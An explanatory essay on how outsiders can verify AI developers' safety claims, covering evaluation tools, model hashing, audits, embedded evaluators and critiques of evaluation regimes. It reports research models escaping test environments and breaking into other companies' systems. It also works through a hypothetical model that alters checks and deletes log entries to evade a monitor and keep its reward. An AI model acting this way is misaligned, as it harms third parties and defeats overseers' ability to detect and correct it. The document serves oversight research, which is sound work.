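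The UK AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a free program for testing AI models. A test in Inspect has a set of tasks, a procedure for giving them to the model, and a rule for scoring the answers. The program keeps a log of the prompts and replies. Another researcher can run the same code on the same model and compare the results, or change one setting to see how much the score depends on it. They can also check the log for correct answers that the scoring rule marked wrong. Inspect comes with many public tests, according to *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

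Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025, tests a model's behaviour more than its knowledge. The tester describes a situation in ordinary language, such as the model finding evidence of fraud at the company it works for. An AI model called the auditor then plays the user and invents the emails and files that the tested model sees. Another AI model reads the conversation and scores it for behaviour such as deception. A researcher who suspects that a rival's chatbot behaves worse than Anthropic's can test both in the same situation.

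A Petri test can't be repeated as exactly as a quiz, because the auditor improvises each conversation. Researchers have to run a situation many times and compare how often the bad behaviour occurs. They also have to trust the AI model that scores the results. The network's guide advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample of answers.

The guide also warns that identical tests can be unfair. Evaluators should score every model in the same way, but a prompt that suits one model may make another look less capable than it is. Publishing the code lets the second model's developer, or anyone else, try a better prompt.

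Outsiders still cannot repeat every test. Companies often test versions of a model that have no safeguards and that the public can't use, so an outsider who asks the public version the same dangerous questions may get refusals. A company may also withhold some questions to keep them out of training data. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even a very detailed report may not let outsiders replicate every result.

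### Whether the tested model is the one in use

All these documents share a weakness, because a company can publish an excellent report on one model and then serve the public a different one under the same name. This can happen without dishonesty, since companies often update their models after release. Mossel (2026) argues in *The Refutability Gap* that such updates prevent other scientists from reproducing published results about what AI can do.

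The problem is worse for models that the public never sees. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. In a *Science* editorial, *Who checks what AI can do?* (2026), Thorsten Holz credited the companies for reporting this but pointed out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened. He concluded that the most important findings about advanced AI are also the hardest to verify.

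Holz slightly overstates the case. One of the victims was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It found and stopped the break-in, and OpenAI took another five days to trace the attack to one of its own tests, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful*. But Hugging Face could see only the break-in, so the public had to rely largely on OpenAI for an account of the test that led to it.

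In 2026 Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, proposed a technical solution based on a comparison with commercial operating systems. Their makers can publish an identifying code for each component, which lets anyone confirm that two copies are the same even though the software is not free to use. AI companies provide nothing like this, so "Model 4.5" may be a different model tomorrow than it is today.

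Publishing a model's weights does not automatically solve the problem, as Tang found while helping SpaceXAI release the recommendation engine behind its "For You" feed. Releasing the weights alone could have helped fraudsters and would not have shown which system was running. Tang's scheme has three steps, with an optional addition to the third.

The company would include an identity hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file, in the name of each version it releases. Changing a single number in the weights would produce a completely different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the weights. *Hashmarks* (2023) gives the example of a website that checks a password by comparing hashes, without storing the password itself.

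The hash commits the company to one exact set of weights. If the company later shows its weights to an inspector, the inspector can check them against the hash. Ordinary users can't, because they don't have the weights, and a dishonest company could display the old hash while running a new model. Tang therefore wants the model to be able to run deterministically, so that the same input always gives the same output. A user could then save an answer, send the same question a month later, and detect a change if the answer differed, though a matching answer would not rule out changes elsewhere. The hash would also have to cover the filters and hidden instructions around the model, since these affect its answers too.

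The company would make a tamper-proof recording of the tests for its system card by running them inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area of a computer chip. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that such chips let someone verify remotely which code is running while the data stays private. The chip would record the complete transcripts and hashes of the inputs, and sign the record.

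Readers would then know that the model with this hash gave these answers, and that nobody had removed the embarrassing ones. But they would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and they would not know how many other times the company had run the tests. The company could run them privately, adjust the model, and record only the run that went well. To prevent this, it would have to commit to a test before running it and account for every attempt. Even a perfect record would not fix a bad test. If the model succeeded at 12 of 40 tasks, the interval for its success rate would still be 18% to 45%.

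Under delayed release, the company would place an identical copy of the system in escrow, where someone would hold it until agreed conditions were met. For example, the condition could be that public models had overtaken it on every risk the company tracks, so that releasing it would add little danger. Once it was released, anyone could calculate the hash, rerun the tests and compare the answers with the transcripts, and expecting these checks would give the company a good reason not to lie.

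By then, though, the model might have been in use for years, and any harm would have happened. The condition might never be met, and someone would have to decide whether it had been. In the meantime, thieves would have another copy to target.

**Cryptographic proof of outputs.** Before the release date, the company could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that a particular answer came from the model with the published hash. These proofs let one party prove a statement without revealing the secret information behind it, so the weights would stay private. This would fill the main gap in the first step, which is that users cannot check which model produced an answer.

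Narula (2025), who works on these technologies, warns that a zero-knowledge proof can show that a computer did a calculation correctly, but not that the data was accurate or complete. A company could prove that its model answered 40 questions safely and leave out a 41st that it answered unsafely. The proofs may also require too much computation. *When verification brings no significant risks, refusal is a confession* describes them as ready for cases with a low volume of confidential data, but a leading model's weights contain a very large volume. Companies might be able to prove only a sample of answers.

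Tang's scheme would make it much harder for a company to test one model and release another. It would have done less about the incidents that worried Holz. The hashes apply to models that a company has deployed, and the recordings cover tests for a system card, but the models that broke into other organisations' systems were research models. To cover research models, companies would have to record their internal experiments too, and let an outsider check that none were missing.

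## The case for confidential access by chosen reviewers

Checking whether a company has left something out of its published records requires seeing the unpublished ones. Supporters of confidential access want outside experts to inspect those records under strict security and publish their conclusions.

Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone is not enough for outside review. Some details would help criminals, which is why companies already withhold parts of their analysis of chemical and biological weapons. Some models never leave the company, so outsiders cannot learn much about them by testing its public products. Published material also takes expertise to interpret, and it can mislead, because a reader cannot tell whether the company softened or held back a bad result.

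Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds a commercial reason for confidentiality. The company does not want to publish everything about its computing power and training, because rivals could use the information. The danger of helping criminals is a better argument for secrecy. A company can describe almost any embarrassing fact as commercially sensitive, which is a reason to let an outside reviewer see what is withheld from the public.

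### Auditors in other industries

Other industries already give chosen outsiders confidential access. A public company lets auditors read its contracts and bank records, while investors see only the accounts and the auditors' opinion of them. Companies also open their files to potential buyers, and their computer systems to penetration testers, who try to break in and then report how they did it.

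Brundage and colleagues draw a different lesson from each industry. Financial auditors check particular figures and also examine internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud. Penetration testers look for weaknesses that nobody thought to put on a checklist and combine several small ones into a serious breach. Aviation engineers treat safety as a property of the whole system, including the people who run it, and study near misses because these often give early warning of a crash.

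Outside checks have also failed in these same industries. The Boeing 737 MAX disasters revealed the danger of letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. Enron and the German payments company Wirecard showed what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Even when auditors do their job well, the public tends to think a clean audit rules out fraud, though auditors promise much less.

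The comparison is weakest on standards. Accountants check a company's books against detailed rules, but there are few settled rules for what makes an AI system safe. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditing needs meaningful standards and strong incentives to comply with them. They don't want to wait for a catastrophe to produce these, as happened with medicines. Companies could sell drugs without approval until after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937, which killed more than 100 people.

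### What an audit would cover

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as verifying a developer's claims and evaluating its practices against relevant standards, using non-public information. They propose audits for "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best. The proposal concerns models whose weights are private, since downloadable models raise different problems.

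Auditors would look at four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour, such as an AI agent permanently deleting important files
- failures of information security, such as theft of the weights
- harm that emerges from the way people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot

Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI. The list covered every incident except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did not cause very significant harm. It leaves out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

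The audit would cover the whole company because a model can pass every test and still be dangerous. Suppose a chatbot reliably refuses to help with cyberattacks. If the company guards the model's weights badly, a thief can copy them and train the refusals away. If the company's researchers use an earlier version without safeguards, that version can do damage before there is a product to test, as OpenAI's research models did at Hugging Face. If managers can overrule the safety team to meet a launch date, the next chatbot may not be tested properly. To find such problems, auditors would have to interview staff and read records of how the company makes decisions and allocates its computing power.

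A company could show its most sensitive material to only some of the auditors, on its own premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Its board would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version. Because companies often change their models, the auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions no longer apply.

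Private firms and non-profit groups would do most of the auditing. Brundage and colleagues think that governments would struggle to recruit enough experts, and that no single institution should have too much power over AI. Governments would set minimum standards for auditors and punish negligent ones. A hospital buying a chatbot could then rely on an audit instead of investigating the developer itself. But if audits remain voluntary, careful companies will bear a cost that careless rivals avoid.

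### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers can see how much the auditors had to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditors do | How much confidence it gives | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examine particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | Limited, because the conclusions depend on that information being right | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
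| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the company | Greater, and it extends to the company as well as its models | The proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Check more claims directly and take fewer assumptions for granted | High, but not enough to exclude serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Verify claims thoroughly enough to withstand a company that is trying to deceive them | Enough to rule out deception that would change the conclusions | Not yet feasible |

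Suppose a company claims that it used no more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model. At AAL-1, the auditors might check that the company's own figures support the claim. At AAL-2, they might compare those figures with internal records and question the engineers. Both checks could miss a training run that the company had deliberately kept out of its records. To rule that out at AAL-4, the auditors would probably have to account for all the company's chips, including undisclosed ones.

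METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first AAL-1 audits. The best reviews at the start of 2026 were therefore at the lowest level, and a company that tried to deceive its auditors might well have succeeded.

### Repeating a test or designing another

A reviewer who doubts a company's safety test can check that test or use a different one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the group's member companies, calls these approaches "confirmation" and "robustness".

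Suppose a company reports that its model fell just short of the danger threshold for doing AI research on its own. A reviewer can check this by repeating the company's test with the same prompts and scoring rules. The reviewer may find that the company ran the test incorrectly, or that slightly rewording a prompt changes the score. A reviewer can also check the assessment without using the model, by judging whether the test measures a dangerous ability and whether the company's conclusion follows from the results. This kind of review relies on documents, which describe how safeguards are supposed to work but may not reveal how they perform.

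A reviewer tests robustness by applying an independent method. METR, for example, has its own tasks for measuring whether a model can do AI research and its own criteria for judging the results. If METR's tasks and the company's test both suggest that the model is below the threshold, readers can be more confident than if METR had only repeated the company's test, because two different tests are less likely to share a flaw. Other reviewers attack a model's safeguards with techniques a criminal might use.

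Independent tests take time and vary in quality, and few people know both how to get the best performance from a model and how to judge its skill at hacking or biology. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for a model far from any danger threshold, while a model near or above one might need both confirmation and independent tests.

The Forum also describes "supplementation", in which a company brings in outside specialists to help with its own assessment. This may improve the assessment, but the specialists are then helping to produce it rather than checking it.

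### The promises of September 2026

In 2025 the Forum recommended giving reviewers only the minimum information they needed. Within about a year, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had promised much more.

In the first of two early trials, one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In the second, that summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) consider both trials valuable but limited. At OpenAI, the investigators could not query the model involved, and they had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

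In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that precautions can keep up. He committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators even if no other company did. The evaluators would help verify that the company was following its stated safety practices. Brittney Ball, in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026), drew attention to Amodei's admission in the essay that although Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

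Sam Altman followed on 12 September by promising employee-level access at OpenAI, according to Mowshowitz. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, which commits their companies to very little. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In October it began giving a METR team employee-like access and said METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

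Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. Charnock and colleagues see several advantages in placing evaluators at AI companies in the same way. An evaluator in the office can use a sensitive system without the company sending anything outside, and can ask an engineer about an odd result as soon as it appears. Evaluators who know the company's systems can also respond faster when something goes wrong.

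Evaluators working inside a company may also come across secrets unrelated to their work. To limit this risk, the company could supervise them, keep them away from unrelated projects, and restrict what they take out of the building. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work at the company continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. If the company refused a request for information, it would have to tell the evaluators why.

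### Five minimum conditions

Six days after Altman's promise, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on AI, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The letter urges all frontier AI companies to embed evaluators, and sets five conditions that would make the results credible:

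1. Evaluators control what they write and disclose any conflicts of interest. AI companies do not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and encourages them to explain where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company has a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety.
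4. The company does not retaliate, through lawsuits for example, if evaluators use reasonable methods and reach unflattering conclusions. Their funding is secure even then.
5. Evaluators have the same access as senior employees who do similar work, including systems, data, tools and offices, and can speak to staff one-on-one. The company may still protect sensitive data that belongs to its customers and other third parties.

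The letter's condition on access is far more demanding than the Frontier Model Forum's advice, which lets a company decide what a reviewer needs to know. Evaluators could look at whatever an employee doing the same job can see, so they would have a better chance of finding a problem that nobody told them about. The signatories want such conditions to become standard and enforceable, and point to AEF-1, an existing set of terms for evaluations, as a start.

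### How evaluators could test a developer's claim

Evaluators with this much access still have to decide what to look for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they take a developer's safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. Apollo's main concern is models that covertly work against their developers, which it calls scheming. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence if it is to continue safely:

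- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer's control.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
- The model never tried to do so while the company was using it internally.
- If the model reasoned about doing so, someone would detect it.

An outsider who tests only the finished model can gather evidence about its tendencies but cannot see what its training rewarded or what it did inside the company.

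The claim about training might come from a company that teaches a model to repair software. In each exercise, the model earns a point if the repaired program passes a set of checks. A monitor reads a log of the model's actions and removes the point if the model cheated, for instance by changing the checks. The company claims that this training never rewarded the model for subverting its oversight.

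The evaluators and the company would first agree on what would disprove the claim. Here, that could be any exercise in which the model scored better by interfering with the monitor than by leaving it alone.

The evaluators would then read the scoring code and the records of the model's attempts. Suppose there are a million attempts, and the evaluators read a random sample of 3,000 without finding any interference. If the model interfered in a share *r* of all attempts, the chance of finding none in the sample is:

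*chance of finding none = (1 − r)³⁰⁰⁰*

This chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.1%, so the evaluators can be fairly confident that interference was rarer than that. But 0.1% of a million is 1,000 attempts, which might be enough to teach the model a bad habit.

The evaluators would also have to search all the records for suspicious actions, such as commands that edit the log. Suppose they find 200 attempts in which the model changed the checks and then deleted the log entry that would have exposed it. The monitor did not detect the cheating, so the model kept its point each time. When the evaluators restore the missing entries and rerun the monitor, it detects the cheating and removes the points. The model had earned rewards by hiding evidence, so the company's claim is false.

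The company might reply that it had already noticed the problem, protected the log and trained the model further. The evaluators could test this claim by giving the same new opportunity to hide evidence to three versions of the model, saved before the exercises, after them and after the repair. If the three versions hid evidence in 1%, 8% and 1% of trials, the repair probably worked, although the last version might only have learned to recognise a test. If the last figure were still 8%, the repair would have failed. Internal messages would show when employees noticed the problem and how they responded.

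Apollo Research calls this kind of investigation a training-run assessment and wants it to become a standard part of AI safety. Bad results would be easier to trust than good ones. One well-documented case is enough to disprove the imaginary company's claim, but if evaluators found none, readers would still have to judge how thoroughly they searched and whether the company gave them all the records.

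### Publishing the evidence as well as the conclusion

Real companies seldom make claims as precise as the one about the software exercises. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' statements about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. No company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face attack, thinks outsiders should investigate these questions as scientists would and publish as much of their evidence as possible.

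Other companies could then copy precautions that worked, and scientists outside the industry could help set standards. Readers could also tell a thorough evaluator from one who was too friendly with the company, which is very hard to do from an overall judgement alone. Cotra accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable. METR described its methods in the Hugging Face report but did not share its prompts or code.

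Apollo's approach partly answers her objection, because Apollo wrote the four claims itself instead of relying on what companies chose to say. Evaluators who checked only those four claims could still miss a danger outside them. Apollo describes its principles as a minimal starting point.

The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories also want embedded evaluators to complement public transparency, not replace it, and they want companies to give independent researchers more access. A small team cannot do the work of all those researchers. For example, a doctor in Nairobi might discover that a chatbot gives bad medical advice in Swahili, which the six people from Apollo Research at OpenAI are unlikely to find.

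## The case against relying on openness and outside review

An outside reviewer can find a dangerous fault and publish it, and the company can release the model anyway. This worries several kinds of sceptic who otherwise agree on little: a campaigner who wants dangerous AI research banned, academics who think people expect too much of transparency, and policy researchers who ask what evaluators will be able to prove once a company lets them in. The developers are milder sceptics who want outside review to play only a supporting role.

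### Whether outside testing serves the companies

Gabriel Alfour, an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, thinks that outside testing has mostly helped AI companies. In a post called *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, he criticised METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. His argument has five premises:

1. Testing makes people safer only if a bad result stops or changes a model.
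2. No law obliges a company to stop or change a model because of a bad result.
3. Companies should have to show that their research is safe, but the present system leaves outsiders to show that a particular model is dangerous.
4. Evaluators depend on the companies for access and share staff and friends with them, so they hesitate to criticise.
5. Testing takes money and talented people away from campaigns for stronger laws.

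Alfour concludes that the companies get free testing and good publicity and give up almost nothing. In his view, as summarised in Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI capabilities*, even a perfectly trustworthy warning matters only if someone is required to act on it. Like Alfour, Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts evaluators' independence, and complains in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the AEF-1 rules overlook pending job offers.

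Alfour took his first two premises partly from Apollo's published plan, which assumed that regulations would require independent audits and action on worrying results. He knew of no model that an outside evaluation had blocked, delayed or restricted before release.

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined how often companies act on such findings. The researchers collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports and classed 179 as significant risks. For each of these, they looked for a specific public response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They found no adequate response for 154 of them, or 86%. Of 211 adverse findings that the researchers could track, 40 had some documented influence on government policy, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

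These figures support Alfour less strongly than they first appear to. The researchers counted a response only if the company publicly linked it to the finding, so they left out quiet fixes. Companies also responded adequately to the other 25 significant findings, and the shortage of binding action suggests they did so mostly by choice.

The burden of proof matters most when a test result is unclear. In the imaginary hacking test described earlier, 40 tasks were too few to show whether the model was above or below the company's danger threshold. The company would therefore release the model if outsiders had to prove it was above the threshold, but would keep it in the laboratory if the company had to prove it was below.

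Alfour thinks companies should bear the burden of proving safety because leading scientists have warned that AI could cause human extinction. He also points out that the UK AI Security Institute does not aim to designate any system as "safe". But if nobody can yet prove that a powerful model is safe, requiring that proof would in effect ban powerful models. Alfour would welcome a ban, but someone who only wants better tests might not.

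Evaluators accept part of his criticism. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR denied that it had audited GPT-4 or Claude. It described its early work on them as informal pilots or research collaborations, done under agreements that gave it no right or responsibility to disclose its findings. METR had more freedom with its later *Frontier Risk Report*, for which four companies provided non-public information without requiring approval of the text, according to Charnock and colleagues. Apollo Research also concedes that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight.

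The main reply to Alfour is that good laws need good tests, because lawmakers can more easily require companies to undergo an evaluation if experts already know how to conduct one. His second premise was also too sweeping, since the EU and California have passed AI safety laws, and the code of practice under the EU's law calls for external evaluations. Defenders of evaluation cite American drug regulation as a parallel, where earlier, weaker rules prepared the way for a 1962 law that required companies to prove their drugs effective as well as safe.

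Evaluations can also inform policy before any such law exists. Manheim argues in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that the imperfect information they give policymakers is far better than none. This is usually true, but a reassuring result can mislead policymakers if the model recognised the test and behaved better than usual.

Alfour objects to outside review that has no consequences. His case would be much weaker if reviewers' findings regularly stopped releases, or if evaluators' work led to binding limits on dangerous models. He thinks the present system does harm and might be worth ending, but he does not reject every possible use of testing.

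The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) found that policy proposals let companies choose which evaluations to run and did not ensure that the results led to action. The institute wanted governments to keep using evaluations but combine them with other tools, including incident reports and monitoring after release.

### What transparency does not provide

Alfour mainly criticises organisations that test models. Other sceptics question the broader idea that people can control a technology once they can see how it works. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, argue that people often confuse seeing a system with understanding and governing it, and they describe ten limits of transparency. Their article first appeared in 2016, before model cards existed, and is about algorithms in general, but several of the limits apply closely to the documents that AI developers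 publish.

The most important objection is that information may not give its readers any power. A nurse might read in a system card that her hospital's chatbot often gets drug doses wrong, but she can't retrain the model, and her manager may not let her stop using it. In *Transparency ≠ Accountability* (2016), the researcher danah boyd warned that algorithmic transparency "creates false hope" and obscures the real politics. For the nurse, the political question is who decides whether the hospital uses the chatbot, which a system card can't settle.

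Even readers with some influence may struggle to use a vague document. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies had published fuller safety frameworks, but with "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-making authority. If a framework doesn't specify how much danger is too much, a journalist can't easily show that the company has broken it.

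Ananny and Crawford also object to leaving individuals to find information, interpret it and act on it. Model cards rely partly on users doing this. It is reasonable to expect this of a programmer choosing between two free models, but a model card does little for someone whose bank uses a chatbot to handle complaints, since she may not know which model the chatbot uses.

Publishing a model or document also doesn't ensure that outsiders can understand it. Anyone can download the billions of numbers in an open-weight model, but even its developers may be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer. Similarly, OpenAI disclosed the format of its virology test for o3, but few readers would have known why the format mattered.

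Companies can also hide an important fact among many unimportant ones. Even if a company is honest throughout a report of several hundred pages, a busy official may be unable to find the two paragraphs that matter. Results can also go out of date because companies often change their models, and they rarely state in their reports when this will happen.

Some of Ananny and Crawford's ten limits of transparency matter less for AI publishing. For example, AI developers already publish at many levels between complete secrecy and complete openness, so they have less need of the warning against treating those as the only choices. The warning that disclosure can do harm applies more to weights and dangerous test questions than to a typical model card.

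Publication alone has sometimes led to a repair, as when the Olmo team corrected its contaminated training data, and such cases count against this argument. But that team already valued open criticism, and the repair did not threaten a profitable product. A stronger counterexample would be a company that gave up substantial revenue because of something outsiders read in its documents.

Ananny and Crawford want people to design accountability with the limits of transparency in mind, without asking developers to stop publishing. For AI models, this could mean giving a nurse a way to report bad doses from a hospital chatbot and giving someone at the hospital the authority to withdraw it.

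### Turning access into evidence

When AI companies promised in September 2026 to let evaluators inside, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raised the question of how to make the results useful. An evaluator with access to a company's building and files has evidence only when she can give outsiders good reasons to believe or reject a claim.

Suppose a company claims that an automatic monitor watches every AI agent its employees use. An evaluator spends a week there, and an engineer shows her the monitor, which lists 1,000 agents and raises an alarm when one tries to delete a protected file. She writes that the company's monitoring "appears robust". Her readers can do very little with this sentence, even if it is correct.

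Her test showed that the monitor could catch one agent on its list, but the company's claim was about every agent. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, recommend asking exactly what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. To test the company's claim, the evaluator needs a second list from a different source, such as records of which programs used the company's computers. If those records show 1,040 agents, the monitor missed 40 of them and the claim is false.

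Mismatches like this are common even in good research. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of GPQA, a respected test of scientific knowledge that people often use to support inflated claims about AI reasoning. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, takes an example from biology. A paper reports that a treatment suppresses the production of a protein, because treated cells contain less of it. But the cells might be breaking the protein down faster.

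The evaluator also has to record what she did. Manheim wants to know what evaluators did, who did it, how, and what the outputs were. In this case, she would state the dates, which computer records she used and how she decided what counted as an agent. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the 40 missing agents were doing important work or were old experiments that somebody forgot to delete. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, sets a similar goal of giving others enough information to understand, trust and responsibly use the result.

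Governments, like companies, can fall short on openness. In August 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticised a White House evaluation framework because the public would not learn which companies it covered, who the "trusted partners" were, or what criteria they would use, leaving outside scholars no way to check the process.

Some details will have to stay secret, but readers should at least know where something is missing. Charnock and colleagues note that METR removed some supporting context from its *Frontier Risk Report* without marking each omission. They also warn about exit clauses, which could persuade more companies to take part but would let them block publication of an adverse finding.

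A finding becomes more useful if someone checks what the company did about it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that the company send the reviewer and an oversight body a record of its corrections and the reasons for them. The reviewer would then retest the system and look for new faults caused by the corrections. After the imaginary company connected its 40 missing agents, the reviewer would compare the two lists again and check that the monitor still worked for the original 1,000.

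The same proposal would give different people different parts of the evidence. The company and the oversight body would get the full record. A business using the model would learn how the model performed in that business's setting, without seeing the developer's trade secrets.

The objection is to treating evaluators' presence as proof of safety, not to letting them in. It would be somewhat weaker if several teams with the same access worked separately and kept reaching the same conclusions, because readers could then give weight to their agreement without seeing every record. But the teams could still all be wrong if the company had shown them the same incomplete files.

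### The developer's own knowledge and responsibility

AI developers generally support outside assessment as an addition to their own safety work. The Frontier Model Forum writes that such assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal processes and corporate governance. It argues that internal teams know their systems deeply and that outsiders bring independence, specialised expertise and a fresh perspective. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside tests as a source of "additional evidence" for claims about a model's abilities and safeguards.

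Employees have advantages over outside reviewers. An engineer who has worked on a model for a year may remember that an earlier version cheated on long programming tasks, and know where to look for the same problem in the new one. An outside reviewer might need weeks to learn this. The Forum adds that repeating a company's test may require a nearly identical version of the model and complete documentation, which are often hard to provide. It also thinks few outside groups can do rigorous and secure assessments.

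Responsibility is a separate reason to put internal work first. The developer decides what to train and when to release it, and its staff have to act at once if an agent starts attacking other companies' computers. An evaluator who publishes a report every three months can't respond in time. Employees may also ignore a warning because they assume the evaluators will deal with it, while the evaluators assume the employees already have.

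The events of summer 2026 weaken the claim that staff know their systems best. Anthropic reviewed its records only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that the review found Anthropic's models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Anthropic's employees had the necessary records all that time but had not noticed the break-ins.

Anthropic's own staff found the break-ins, and Apollo Research acknowledges that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Developers can use this to argue that outsiders know too little. But outsiders know so little partly because developers decide what to show them, so the argument is also a reason to give them more access.

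The Forum says employees who are "sufficiently independent" of the teams responsible for a model could carry out some of the open-ended tests that outsiders usually design. This would leave room for companies to do even more of the checking themselves. These employees may well find mistakes their colleagues missed, but they still work for the company whose claims they are testing.

If embedded evaluators kept finding serious faults that employees had overlooked, the claim about superior knowledge would be hard to defend. The claim about responsibility would still hold, because the company would still have to repair the faults. Most supporters of outside review would accept this, just as they expect an audited company to keep proper accounts.

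Developers therefore accept outside review, but their position does not require them to act on its findings. The Forum wants assessors to make recommendations that can inform a developer's decisions, but it leaves those decisions to the developer. Alfour objects to this arrangement because a company could receive a warning about its model, disagree with it and carry on.

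## Whether outsiders find faults in published material and get them fixed

Supporters of publication predict that people outside a company will read what it publishes, find the mistakes and get them corrected. Programmers made the same prediction about open-source software in the 1990s. Eric Raymond wrote in his essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He meant that if enough people read and use a program, someone will soon notice each fault, and someone will find it easy to fix.

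The Heartbleed flaw is the usual counterexample to the claim that outsiders will find faults in published code. In April 2014 the public learned that OpenSSL, free software that encrypted the traffic of a large share of the world's websites, had contained this serious flaw for about two years. Computers running OpenSSL could send each other a short message and ask for it back, but the program did not check the message's actual length. An attacker could send one word, claim that it was 64,000 characters long, and receive the word plus whatever came next in the other computer's memory, which might include passwords. Anyone could have read the faulty code, but OpenSSL had only one full-time developer and few people were checking his team's work. After a Google engineer and a Finnish security firm separately found the flaw, the OpenSSL team repaired it within days.

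Raymond was therefore right about what happens when enough people look, but publication does not guarantee that enough people will. The same is true of the data, tests, code and documents that AI developers publish.

### Child abuse images in a public dataset

LAION, a German non-profit, published the dataset LAION-5B in 2022. It contained 5.8 billion links to web images, each with a text description, and developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began examining it in September 2023, after a tip from another researcher who had seen worrying keywords in a public dataset, according to Fortune (2023).

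Thiel could not open the suspicious links, because possessing images of child abuse can be a crime even for someone collecting evidence. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the team mainly used software that computes a fingerprint of each image and compares it with those of known abuse images. The team reported its matches to child-protection organisations, and one in Canada confirmed them where it could. The search found 3,226 suspected images, of which outsiders validated 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

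LAION withdrew the dataset on the day of the report. LAION (2024) reports that it then obtained more than 16 million fingerprints from British and Canadian child-protection groups, and further lists from Thiel. It had computed fingerprints for its own images in 2023 to prevent tampering with the dataset, so it could compare the lists without opening any links. It removed 2,236 links, though many of them probably no longer worked. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. By then Human Rights Watch had also reported 399 links to images that might reveal private information about children, and LAION removed those too.

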